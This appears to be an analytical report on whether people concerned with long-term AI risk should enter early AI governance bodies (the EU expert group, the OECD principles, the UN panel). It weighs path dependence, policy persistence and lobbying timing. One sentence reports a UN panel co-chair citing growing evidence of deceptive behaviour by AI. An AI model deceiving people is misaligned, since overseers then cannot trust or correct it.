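# Influencing Early AI Governance Bodies from a Long-Term Risk Perspective

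## The forums, the people and the argument for acting early

AI governance covers the norms, laws, institutions and procedures through which societies decide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these institutions are young. Since 2018 the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies that sets economic standards), the United Nations and several national governments have created expert groups, agencies, summits and law-making procedures for AI. An early-stage governance body is a forum, expert group, agency or rule-making process that has not yet settled its mandate (the written statement of what it may and must work on), its membership or its working methods.

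People who worry about severe or irreversible harm from advanced AI have tried to influence AI governance bodies almost from the start, reasoning that an institution is easier to shape while it is forming. They may well be right, but the argument depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false, and much of the early writing in its favour came from people already trying to influence these bodies.

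### What a new body settles first

In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) sorts the founding choices into purpose (what the body is for), geography (who belongs to it and how far its authority reaches) and capacity (its staff and infrastructure). Purpose has practical consequences. Stix points out that even a body that exists only to coordinate others decides which members to admit and which of their efforts to amplify.

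The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI shows how early these choices are made. In June 2018 the Commission picked 52 experts from nearly 500 applicants, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The agenda for the first meeting, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), allotted one hour and fifty minutes to the welcome, the mandate, the rules of procedure, the work plan, the appointment of a chair and questions. By then officials had divided the members into two working groups, one for ethics and one for policy and investment. The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also record that when members asked how much "AI" covered, officials said they wanted a broad definition but did not want the group to spend all its time on the matter.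 When members asked how to treat the progress of AI over the years, officials said the group should look at short and long time scales. That left an opening for people concerned with advanced systems. One of them, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who finances research on existential risk, was a member and attended the meeting.

The group wrote a definition anyway, which AI HLEG (2019) published as the shared understanding behind its other documents. Stix used it in her paper two years later. The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread much more widely, and the OECD now lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among its users. According to the OECD's record of its AI principles, an informal group of over 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare them.

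Founders also decide which risks a body may look at. In 2025 diplomats negotiated the terms of two UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In June the second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft limited the resolution itself to the non-military domain, and the fourth, dated 17 July, extended that limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly (2025) kept that wording when it adopted the resolution on 26 August, so military AI is outside both bodies' remit.

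The Assembly also told the Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington reports that the members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

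Other forums are less formal. The AI summits have no permanent headquarters and pass from one host government to the next; the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions India as host in February 2026 and Geneva for 2027. The OECD principles are not legally binding, though 42 countries signed up to them on the first day, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

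| From | Forum | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | The Commission appoints 52 experts. They produce ethics guidelines with seven requirements, then 33 policy recommendations, as the European Commission lists them. |
| 2019 | OECD AI Principles | 42 countries adopt the first intergovernmental guidelines on AI in May. |
| 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | Governments form working groups to strengthen shared norms. Stix counts 15 founding members. |
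| 2021 | EU AI Act | The Commission proposes a risk-based law in April, with new bodies to test and certify AI systems. |
| 2023 | AI summits and AI safety institutes | Britain hosts the first summit at Bletchley Park in November. Britain and the United States announce the first institutes. |
| 2025 | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | The UN General Assembly creates both in August. The Panel has 40 members. |

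### Who holds a long-term risk perspective

People with a long-term risk perspective give great weight to severe or irreversible harm from AI systems more capable than today's, even if those systems arrive soon. Many came to this perspective through longtermism, the moral view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, and through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

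In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that longtermists care especially about existential risks, meaning extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Many came to AI policy from what he called the superintelligence perspective, which concerns whether people could control a machine agent far more able than any human. Dafoe wanted them to consider two other perspectives as well. In the ecology perspective, many AI systems coexist, some like agents and others more like services or companies. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which can change wages, surveillance and military strength without any single system surpassing people.

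Which of these pictures is right affects where effort should go. Anyone who expects one laboratory to build a superintelligence soon has reason to concentrate on that laboratory. If the danger spreads through economies and armed forces, existing institutions do more to determine the outcome, so influencing them is worth more. The case for spending years on public committees therefore relies on Dafoe's second and third pictures, although a state can also regulate a laboratory. One of his examples, that better sensors and autonomous weapons might make nuclear war more likely, is the kind of subject the Panel cannot take up because the UN limits it to non-military matters.

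The community's roots are older than its policy work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety research to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns later became a research agenda in the technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Ben Garfinkel goes back further in his contribution to *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021). He sees considerable continuity between the community and futurists of the 1980s and 1990s who feared extinction through nanotechnology, though he offers this only as an impression.

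Open Philanthropy made its first AI governance grants around 2015, according to *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser 2021). Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's funding in this area, credits Dafoe with the phrase "longtermist AI governance". He guessed that "a few thousand" people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 40% of respondents put the long-term future first, and 40% of the estimated 6,500 or so active members is about 2,600. Far fewer had the skills for AI policy, so most of his grants supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the longtermist outlook and might never have heard of it.

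### Present harms, advanced AI and an ageing label

A second community works on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination by biased models and automated decisions for which nobody is accountable. Its members draw on law, social science and critical theory, and ask whose values a system embodies, while safety researchers ask whether anyone can control it. Relations between the two communities have often been poor. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes one side dismissing long-term concerns as an overblown distraction, and some on the other claiming that long-term problems dwarf all near-term ones.

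Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within one community, and only 9.5% of papers mixed the two vocabularies. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that touched both fields, which is evidence against two completely separate communities. Because the study covers academics at technical conferences, it cannot show how members of a government committee behave towards each other.

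"Near-term" and "long-term" were always rough names for this division, because they reduce several disagreements to one about dates. A person can expect extreme harm soon, or mild harm that lasts for generations. The boundary between the two terms has also shifted with time. In 2020, Dafoe defined advanced AI as systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of that year, a threshold that later models have crossed. Muehlhauser guessed in 2021 that if a decisive period for AI came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and the start of that range has passed. The leading laboratories now write safety frameworks around dangerous capabilities in models they are training or selling. When the UN Panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science cannot currently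 guarantee against catastrophic harm as capabilities grow (United Nations, 2026).

Some researchers have renamed the field accordingly. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines its field to include "existing and future AI systems" and does not exclude work because of its motive or terminology. The long-term risk perspective still differs in the weight it gives to severity and irreversibility.

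### Three premises

The broad case for acting early has official backing. The Panel found that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). He argued that governments and citizens lose influence over the result as the technology moves ahead of any common rules.

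That is a reason for governments to make rules. A reason for one group of people to enter the rule-making early needs more:

1. Early choices last.
2. Those who are present early shape them.
3. People with a long-term risk perspective can take part at acceptable cost.

The claim that early choices last rests on path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Lock-in is the end stage, when an earlier choice has become too difficult to reverse in practice. Stix holds that new institutions are difficult to change once established, so their make-up will "constrain or catalyse" later policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe a "closing window of opportunity" as public perceptions and stakeholder interests settle. Stix knew such a body from within because she was coordinating the Commission's expert group at the time, but both papers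 rely on general research on institutions and were written too early to observe how AI bodies change over time.

The premise is false if bodies can easily reopen their founding texts, or if newer bodies make the old ones irrelevant. There is some evidence that founding texts can be reopened. In 2023 officials saw what the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* calls a "window of opportunity", and the OECD Council adopted a new definition of an AI system that November. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes a wider update of the principles in 2024, prompted by advances in general-purpose and generative AI. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue at its session that opens in September 2027. A late entrant, meaning an actor who joins a field after others have set its main rules, members or definitions, would have found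 an opening at the OECD about four years after it adopted the Recommendation. It is harder to tell whether such openings allow more than adjustments, and research on older institutions is more informative on that question.

The concerns of those who are absent make it plausible that early participants shape the outcome. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, warns that others are building the governance of advanced AI without substantial African input, and that the resulting rules may not reflect African priorities. But harm to those left out does not show that taking part would give them influence. The premise fails if governments or companies determine the result regardless of who takes part, or if a body's output never reaches the people who decide.

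Dafoe's own example, the attempt by American officials and scientists in 1945 and 1946 to design international control of nuclear weapons, illustrates the difficulty. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended, he says, on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that experts need trusted access to those with power. The example also allows a less hopeful reading, since international control failed even though experts were involved early and had a good plan.

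Researchers close to this community knew that the influence of experts on policy was an unsettled question. The list that Anderljung and Carlier compiled in June 2021 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that developed at Dafoe's institute, opens with a proposal by Waqar Zaidi to study whether nuclear strategists had any effect on American policy from 1945 through the 1950s. He wrote that the answer should change estimates of how much influence people like them could have on AI governance. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, the post that introduced the list, cautions that each idea represents only its author's view, but Zaidi's proposal still treated the question as open three years after the EU group first met.

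A body can also be open to influence but have little power over the states that matter most. The United States objected to the UN Panel and to how the UN had chosen it. According to the Inquirer, the US representative said "We will not cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

Places in these forums are also scarce, and each one takes someone away from other work. About one applicant in ten joined the EU group, and the United Nations (2026) chose its 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, or about one in 65. A community of a few thousand people, most without policy experience, cannot staff many forums. The third premise is false if taking part does less good than the work people give up for it, if visible lobbying provokes a reaction that outlasts the lobbying, or if the participants ask for the wrong things.

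Asking for the wrong things seems the most serious of these possibilities. Some people would therefore wait, because future systems and the politics around them may differ too much from today's for present work to help. Stix and Maas reply that few hold this view firmly and that current policy work may stay useful for longer than sceptics assume. But after hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, Muehlhauser found "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk. Dafoe thought that any detailed plan for international control written many years ahead was almost bound to fail. He attributed roughly 80% of the value of governance research to the expertise, contacts and credibility it builds.

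On that view, it is less risky to join early, learn how a body works and earn trust, but wait to press for particular clauses until the goals are clearer. Waiting gives up part of the benefit expected under the first premise, since others will write the lasting clauses in the meantime. But pressing for clauses at once is also risky, because a mistaken early choice does more harm when it is harder to reverse.

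## How early choices in an institution become hard to change

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because switching to an alternative becomes harder. Pierson, a political scientist, borrows the economists' term "increasing returns" for this process. The case for joining governance bodies early depends on this narrow meaning. The broader claim that earlier events affect later ones doesn't help anyone decide when to join, because an early choice could just as well provoke a reaction that pushes the institution the other way.

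### How a head start grows

The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four conditions under which a technology that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, even if a rival would have served people better in the long run. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, argues that institutions often meet all four.

People have a reason to keep an institution that would be hard to set up again. A new regulator needs staff, procedures and legal powers before it can handle a single case, and anyone who wants to replace it must put all of these in place again. The existing regulator also gains an advantage as officials and company lawyers become skilled at working with its forms and definitions, because much of that skill loses its value if the forms and definitions change.

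Coordination effects arise when an option becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Railways are a standard example. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over track width, and expects early decisions about AI to have similarly lasting effects. Legal definitions work in much the same way. Each government that adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system makes it more convenient for the next to do so, because companies and regulators can then use the same term across borders.

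Arthur's remaining condition is adaptive expectations, meaning that people back whatever they expect to win. A government unsure which AI forum will matter most will probably send its best officials to the one it expects other governments to take seriously. If enough governments do this, they make the forum important.

### The urn

The Pólya urn, a simple mathematical model, shows why timing matters so much under these conditions. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

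If the urn holds $r$ red balls out of $n$, the next draw is red with probability $r/n$. The expected share of red after that draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1} + \frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1} = \frac{r}{n}$$

At any moment, the best forecast of the final share of red balls is the current share, so the forecast changes only when a ball is drawn. If the first four draws are all red, the urn then holds five red balls and one black, and the expected final share of red rises from 0.50 to about 0.83. If the four red draws instead come after 100 draws that split evenly, the urn goes from 51 red and 51 black to 55 red and 51 black, and the expected share rises only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

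The simplest argument for trying to influence an institution early is that the same intervention has a larger effect. In the urn model, influencing the institution means adding extra balls. One extra red ball before the first draw raises the expected share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. After 100 balanced draws, one extra red ball raises it only from 0.500 to about 0.505, and a latecomer would need to add 51 to reach 2/3.

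But the early ball only improves the odds. Red still ends up in the minority in one urn out of four, because the urn holds so few balls at first that the next draws can outweigh the early one. The latecomer who adds 51 balls, by contrast, is almost certain of a red majority. Pierson lists unpredictability among the main properties of such processes, alongside inflexibility and the possibility of getting stuck with an inferior result. Advocates of early action tend to stress the inflexibility, but the unpredictability matters just as much to them, since it means that many early efforts will fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

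The urn also leaves something out. Nobody can take a ball away, whereas legislators can repeal a law and ministers can close an agency.

### Why mistakes in politics are slow to correct

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized this line of argument in 1995. They argued that markets rarely stay on a bad path that anyone could have avoided, because investors can make money by backing a better option. They also argued that if nobody could have known better at the time, it makes little sense to call the result inefficient.

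Pierson thinks the argument that bad early choices get corrected has considerable merit for firms choosing a technology but is much weaker for politics. A badly run agency seldom has a competitor that could take over its work. Its results are hard to measure, so people may not notice that it is failing, or may blame the wrong part of it. Politicians also have short time horizons. The drawbacks of changing course come now, while the benefits usually arrive under a successor. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined when an adviser urged him to deal with Social Security's long-term finances, saying he would not spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

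Founders often make change harder on purpose, a point Pierson takes from the political scientist Terry Moe. Politicians expect their opponents to win office eventually, so they design agencies that opponents will find difficult to control, even if they lose control too. Some rules require a large majority or unanimity to amend. People in authority can also rewrite other rules in their own favour, which widens a small initial advantage.

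Pierson's article is mostly theory, and its evidence is mixed. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1% of the population, with a lower threshold for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it about a century or more after their founding. But the sample contains only organisations that had already grown very large. It leaves out the many that failed while small, which a new AI body resembles more closely. Pierson also concedes that governments can sometimes force a switch from one path to another, as Britain did when it moved towards metric units, although he thinks this is rare where switching is expensive.

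### Purpose, geography and capacity

Stix cites Pierson when she urges founders of AI bodies to think about the path they are setting. Her descriptions of purpose, geography and capacity suggest how each might become hard to change, though she does not argue this separately for each one.

Stix describes four purposes a governance body can have. A coordinator aligns its members' efforts, an analyser collects and interprets information, a developer drafts policies that governments are likely to adopt, and an investigator checks whether companies or governments follow the rules. To move from one purpose to another, a body would need staff with different skills and may need new legal powers, as well as a new mandate. For example, an analyser can work with public information and whatever companies choose to share, but an investigator may need the power to demand internal documents, and companies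 have an obvious reason to object to that. Stix thinks a coordinator's initial members will probably set its focus, which could give the founders a "first mover advantage".

The geographic makeup of an institution becomes hard to change because existing members often decide who may join. Stix warns that admitting or excluding a country can become a political provocation. Founding states are also likely to expect posts for their nationals, so a change in membership disrupts staffing too. Arthur's point about expectations also applies to states, since a forum can grow even if it suits some of its members badly. Stix describes governments that might join a network against their own interests rather than be complete outsiders.

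A body without its own computing power, data, testing facilities and technical staff must ask outsiders what the technology can do. Stix notes that whoever becomes its only source of information can shape the rules, possibly to their own advantage. This lack of capacity can perpetuate itself, since officials with no technical colleagues may not know what to ask the experts they consult. Even so, capacity looks like the easiest of the three to change, because a government can buy equipment and hire people, while widening a mandate or admitting a new member normally requires the consent of others who may prefer things as they are.

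### The Collingridge dilemma

Founders therefore make their most powerful decisions when they know least about what to decide. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily control a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so entangled with the economy and everyday life that controlling it is slow and expensive.

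In AI governance, the dilemma applies to both the technology and the institutions that people build around it. Stix says path dependence would be less of a concern if experts could forecast AI progress and agreed about it. But they disagree, and she considers it difficult or impossible to tell which frameworks governments will need. The OECD, for example, has rewritten its definition of an AI system.

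Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. In law, a review clause helps by obliging a body to reopen a rule at a set time or when a set condition is met. But if an early entrant makes a rule easy to improve, opponents can also easily weaken it, which is why Moe's politicians would avoid such flexibility. Somebody who is confident in a safety rule will want to entrench it, while somebody who is unsure will want it to stay easy to reopen and will then have less reason to hurry. Given the lack of agreement on goals that Muehlhauser reported, it seems better to keep most detailed rules easy to reopen, though perhaps not a mandate that merely allows a body to look at severe risks.

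### A century of close referendums

None of this establishes how long early choices last in practice. The most careful measurement is in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), for which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 American state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900.

A popular measure that fails today may pass in five years, in which case the first vote made little difference in the long run. Counting how many successful policies survived would therefore not show how much the votes mattered. Freitas-Groff instead compared policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, using only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50%. Proposals that get 50.5% of the vote should on average resemble those that get 49.5% in popularity and subject. Chance largely decides which of them pass, so if the two groups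 still differ decades later, the vote itself is the most likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points, and the effect persisted 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the policies that failed passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades, and the gap was fairly stable after that. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) gives a sense of how failed policies catch up. It found that places where a local referendum on land conservation barely failed went on to hold, on average, about half a referendum more than places where one barely passed.

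Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. He says effective altruist organisations had typically assumed that a policy success was worth about five extra years, which he thinks is more than ten times too low. One reader replied that the five years might already allow for other losses, such as a policy that stays in force but stops mattering. Freitas-Groff agreed that the length of the effect and its yearly value depend on each other, and said he could see using 50 to 100 years.

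The explanation that best fits Freitas-Groff's data is fading attention, not increasing returns. He found no evidence that people changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies built their own support over time. A referendum briefly makes a subject prominent, then most people stop thinking about it, and the result stands because few of them care enough to reopen it. As in Pierson's account, the policy lasts, but it is more fragile, because renewed attention could undo a law that survives because people have forgotten it.

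Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election. How important a policy seemed and how much it would cost made no difference. This matters for AI rules, which attract steady press coverage and lobbying, and which people keep finding new reasons to revisit as the technology changes. Policies also seem to persist less when negotiators can strengthen or weaken them. Failed tax measures and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Much AI regulation can be adjusted in this way, since legislators can change a threshold or a reporting duty without dropping it.

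However, the effect may be larger for proposals that nobody else would have made. In the main comparison, somebody had already put the policy on the ballot and could try again after losing. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign to propose and pass a policy raises the chance that the policy is in place later by about 60 percentage points, though this figure relies on a fairly strong assumption about repeated attempts. For people with a long-term risk perspective, this is a reason to work on issues that other participants are ignoring rather than join well-known disputes.

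He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums outside the United States, so the result is probably not specific to state ballots. However, all of these comparisons concern laws rather than expert groups, and there are good reasons to expect a statute to outlast an advisory body.

The main reason is that a statute normally stays in force until a majority repeals it, whereas an advisory body needs continued support to survive. Its members' terms expire, its budget needs renewal, and the officials who convened it can stop asking for its advice. The members of the UN's scientific panel, for example, serve fixed terms, and governments have already renamed or merged several AI bodies. Companies also reorganise their work to comply with a statute, which gives them some interest in keeping it stable, while few make comparable investments in response to advice. Stix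 reports that several governments tried to create commissioners to speak for future generations, and that most of these efforts failed after a short time. This is discouraging because people with a long-term risk perspective would ask for a similar office.

Advice can still have an effect after the adviser leaves. According to Stix, the guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group contributed to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. A member of a temporary group may therefore have a lasting effect if the group's wording reaches a statute, but much less of one if it stays in a report.

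### Layering, drift and conversion

Other political scientists think that theories of path dependence exaggerate stability. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), argue that institutions can change profoundly through small steps, without a crisis and often without anyone rewriting the founding text. They describe several ways in which this happens:

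- Layering: people add new rules beside or on top of the old ones.
- Drift: the rules stay the same, but the world changes around them, so their effect changes.
- Conversion: people use existing rules for a new purpose.

Mahoney and Thelen connect these kinds of change to two features of an institution: how easily defenders of the existing rules can block a change, and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules. Where defenders are strong, reformers tend to add a layer if the rules leave little freedom, while drift is more likely if they leave more. Weak defenders and loose rules favour conversion, and where defenders are weak but the rules are strict, reformers may replace the rules outright. Intergovernmental AI forums that work by consensus have strong defenders almost by definition, so one should mostly expect layering and drift there.

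The World Health Organization has experienced both persistence and layering. Its 1946 constitution created powerful regional organisations, partly because a health bureau for the Americas had existed since 1902 and its members wanted to keep it. The regional structure has lasted, much as Pierson would predict, but the funding has changed. Member states' dues were at first the main source of income. Governments and private foundations then added voluntary contributions, mostly for purposes the donors chose, and by the late 2010s these supplied roughly four-fifths of the budget. The Gates Foundation became one of the largest contributors without having a vote in the World Health Assembly, where member states make the organisation's main decisions. This layering shifted a great deal of influence over priorities while the constitution stayed in place.

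Drift affected the organisation's rules on epidemics, whose old wording lasted a long time without doing much good. By the 1980s the International Health Regulations required countries to report outbreaks of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The list stayed the same as HIV spread and Ebola outbreaks recurred. Governments called for a revision in 1995 but did not adopt one until 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The revision extended the regulations to cover health emergencies of any origin.

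Anyone who hopes to secure a particular clause in an early AI text should worry that the clause will last but stop mattering. A rule that lists specific kinds of system or sets a numerical threshold may survive word for word even when it no longer covers the dangerous systems. Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy or a version of it was in force, and he acknowledges that a policy can remain in force after it has stopped mattering. He suggests that transformative AI might cause this.

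The two theories can be reconciled. Stix notes that it can be easier to add a new institution than to change or dismantle an old one, which is a reason to expect layering wherever founding choices are hard to reverse. She also observes that governments often respond to unexpected events by using existing institutions and legal texts, because that is quicker than starting again. Early texts therefore keep some influence, but whoever is present during the emergency decides how to use them. If an early entrant secures a good mandate and then leaves, later participants can use it, including those with quite different aims.

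### Comparing early and late entry

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. The model and its numbers are hypothetical and come from no study. Let $p$ be the chance of changing an institutional choice, $s$ the chance that the change survives any given year, and $t$ the number of years before the change starts to matter. Then

$$\text{Value} = p \times s^t$$

Suppose an early entrant has a 20% chance of securing a change five years before it matters, while a late entrant has a 10% chance of securing it two years before it matters. The early entrant is twice as likely to succeed, but there are three more years in which the change could be undone.

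| Yearly survival rate ($s$) | Early entry ($p = 0.20$, $t = 5$) | Late entry ($p = 0.10$, $t = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 (half-life of 50 years) | 0.187 | 0.097 |
| 0.90 | 0.118 | 0.081 |
| 0.79 | about 0.063 | about 0.063 |
| 0.70 | 0.034 | 0.049 |

The two values are equal when $0.20 \times s^5 = 0.10 \times s^2$, which gives $s^3 = 0.5$ and $s$ of about 0.79. Above that rate early entry does better, and below it late entry does. If AI rules lasted as long as the state policies in Freitas-Groff's data, early entry would do clearly better. For an advisory body that faces a 30% chance each year of closing or losing its relevance, late entry would do better. Most AI bodies are too young for anyone to know where they fall between these cases.

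A constant survival rate is also a simplification. Freitas-Groff found that the effect of a vote declined fastest in the early years, the years that matter here, so a 50-year half-life probably overstates the value of early entry. Treating the two strategies as mutually exclusive has the opposite effect, because someone who enters early can stay, defend the change and try again if it fails, although this takes people away from other work for longer.

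The most important omission is that entrants may ask for the wrong change. Suppose that early entrants choose a beneficial change 70% of the time, that late entrants, who have seen more of the technology, do so 90% of the time, and that a mistaken change does as much harm as a good one does good. The average benefit of a successful change is then $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ for early entrants and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ for late ones. Early entrants are still twice as likely to succeed, but each success is worth half as much on average, so these differences cancel out. Early changes are also exposed to reversal for three more years, so late entry is better at every survival rate below 1.

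## What research on lobbying and agenda-setting says about timing

The comparison of early and late entry assumed that early entrants are twice as likely to succeed. Research on lobbying should be able to test this, but Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk (2023) note in *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?* that studies of interest groups have rarely looked at timing. Political scientists have written much more about how issues come up for decision. In their accounts, whether entry is early depends as much on events as on the institution's age.

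### Three streams and a window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking in the American federal government as three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people in government come to see a condition as a problem that needs action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in public mood, which give decision-makers reasons to act or not to act. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

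Nobody can schedule a policy window. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, and *Viral Lobbying* (Crepaz, Junk and colleagues, 2022) treats the outbreak of Covid-19 as a textbook example. It notes that the pandemic also drew attention to older problems, such as understaffed hospitals. People who had worked on those problems for years suddenly had an audience.

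Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many policy windows open but most close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to another problem. Kingdon thought that an idea first has to "soften", meaning that specialists adjust it until enough people can accept it, and this took a long time in the large system he studied. So someone who starts drafting a proposal when a window opens will usually finish after it has closed.

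Someone who joins a forum late can therefore still be ready before a policy window opens. If a serious accident happens and a member who has attended an expert group since its first meeting has no proposal ready, a newcomer with a workable draft may well have more influence that month. People who had prepared benefited in this way when government interest in AI surged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* suggests that late entrants can also sometimes save time by skipping the work of softening up an audience. They can find a sympathetic audience elsewhere, or import a solution with a reputation for working in another place. For example, a duty to report AI incidents could borrow from aviation.

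Kingdon's scheme is more useful as advice about preparing than as a way to predict, because once any policy passes, an observer can say that the streams must have met. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply the scheme superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results.

### Long calm and sudden change

In 1955 many Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) set out to explain such reversals in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the outline for a book they published in 1993. They followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety, and compared press coverage and public attention with government action.

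In the sequence they describe, industry and friendly officials build institutions to promote a technology while the public is excited about it. These institutions can become what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as control over both the definition of an issue and institutional access to it. Policy then changes only in small steps, sometimes for decades. The monopoly breaks when the public comes to see the issue differently and new people gain access to decision-making, and policy can then change quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled American nuclear policy from 1947 to 1974, according to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, and political scientists still use it as a standard example of a closed system that collapsed.

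Baumgartner and Jones's work supports early entry in one respect. They argue that a brief burst of self-reinforcing change can affect policy for decades, so the people present during the burst design arrangements that outlast it. But a late entrant can still win without constitutional change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* argues that the same institutions and rules produce both the many small adjustments and the occasional radical departure. A late entrant probably cannot win by joining a settled monopoly and arguing for a different policy on its terms. The wait may also be long. The Atomic Energy Commission kept control for 27 years, and a similar wait would be too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within ten.

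Baumgartner and Jones wanted to show how powerful industries can lose, so their cases are a poor guide to how often they do.

### Choosing another venue

Late entrants who find one institution closed can take the issue to another. Baumgartner and Jones argue that several venues can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at the same time. In their work on nuclear power, they call the venues outside a monopoly "avenues of appeal for the disaffected". A regulator that exists to promote reactors will treat them as a source of energy, while a court or a state legislature may be willing to treat them as a hazard.

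AI policy is made in many venues. Someone worried about AI in nuclear command systems, which the UN's scientific panel cannot address, could try an arms control forum or a national parliament. Someone too late to influence an OECD definition may still influence the law that adopts it.

The institution most willing to listen may have little power, which limits what changing venue can achieve. Opponents can also change venue. If an early entrant secures good wording in one forum, they can ask a second forum for something else. Each additional AI body therefore reduces the value of having arrived first at any one of them, unless the others copy the first body's texts.

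### Who gains from moving first

Organised groups have a good reason not to start lobbying on an issue early. Attention is the scarcest resource in Washington, according to *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2011). Members introduce more than 8,000 bills in each two-year Congress and pass about 400, so a group that starts too soon will probably waste its effort. Most groups wait for a sign that the issue will advance, such as a congressional hearing. Baumgartner and colleagues compared lobbying registrations in 56 policy areas over sixteen half-year periods from 1996 to 2003 and found that more hearings brought more lobbyists, even after allowing for how many had been active in the previous period.

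A group that starts lobbying early therefore faces almost no competition, but the issue may never reach a decision. Competitors arrive when a decision is near, which is when the early work has to influence the outcome.

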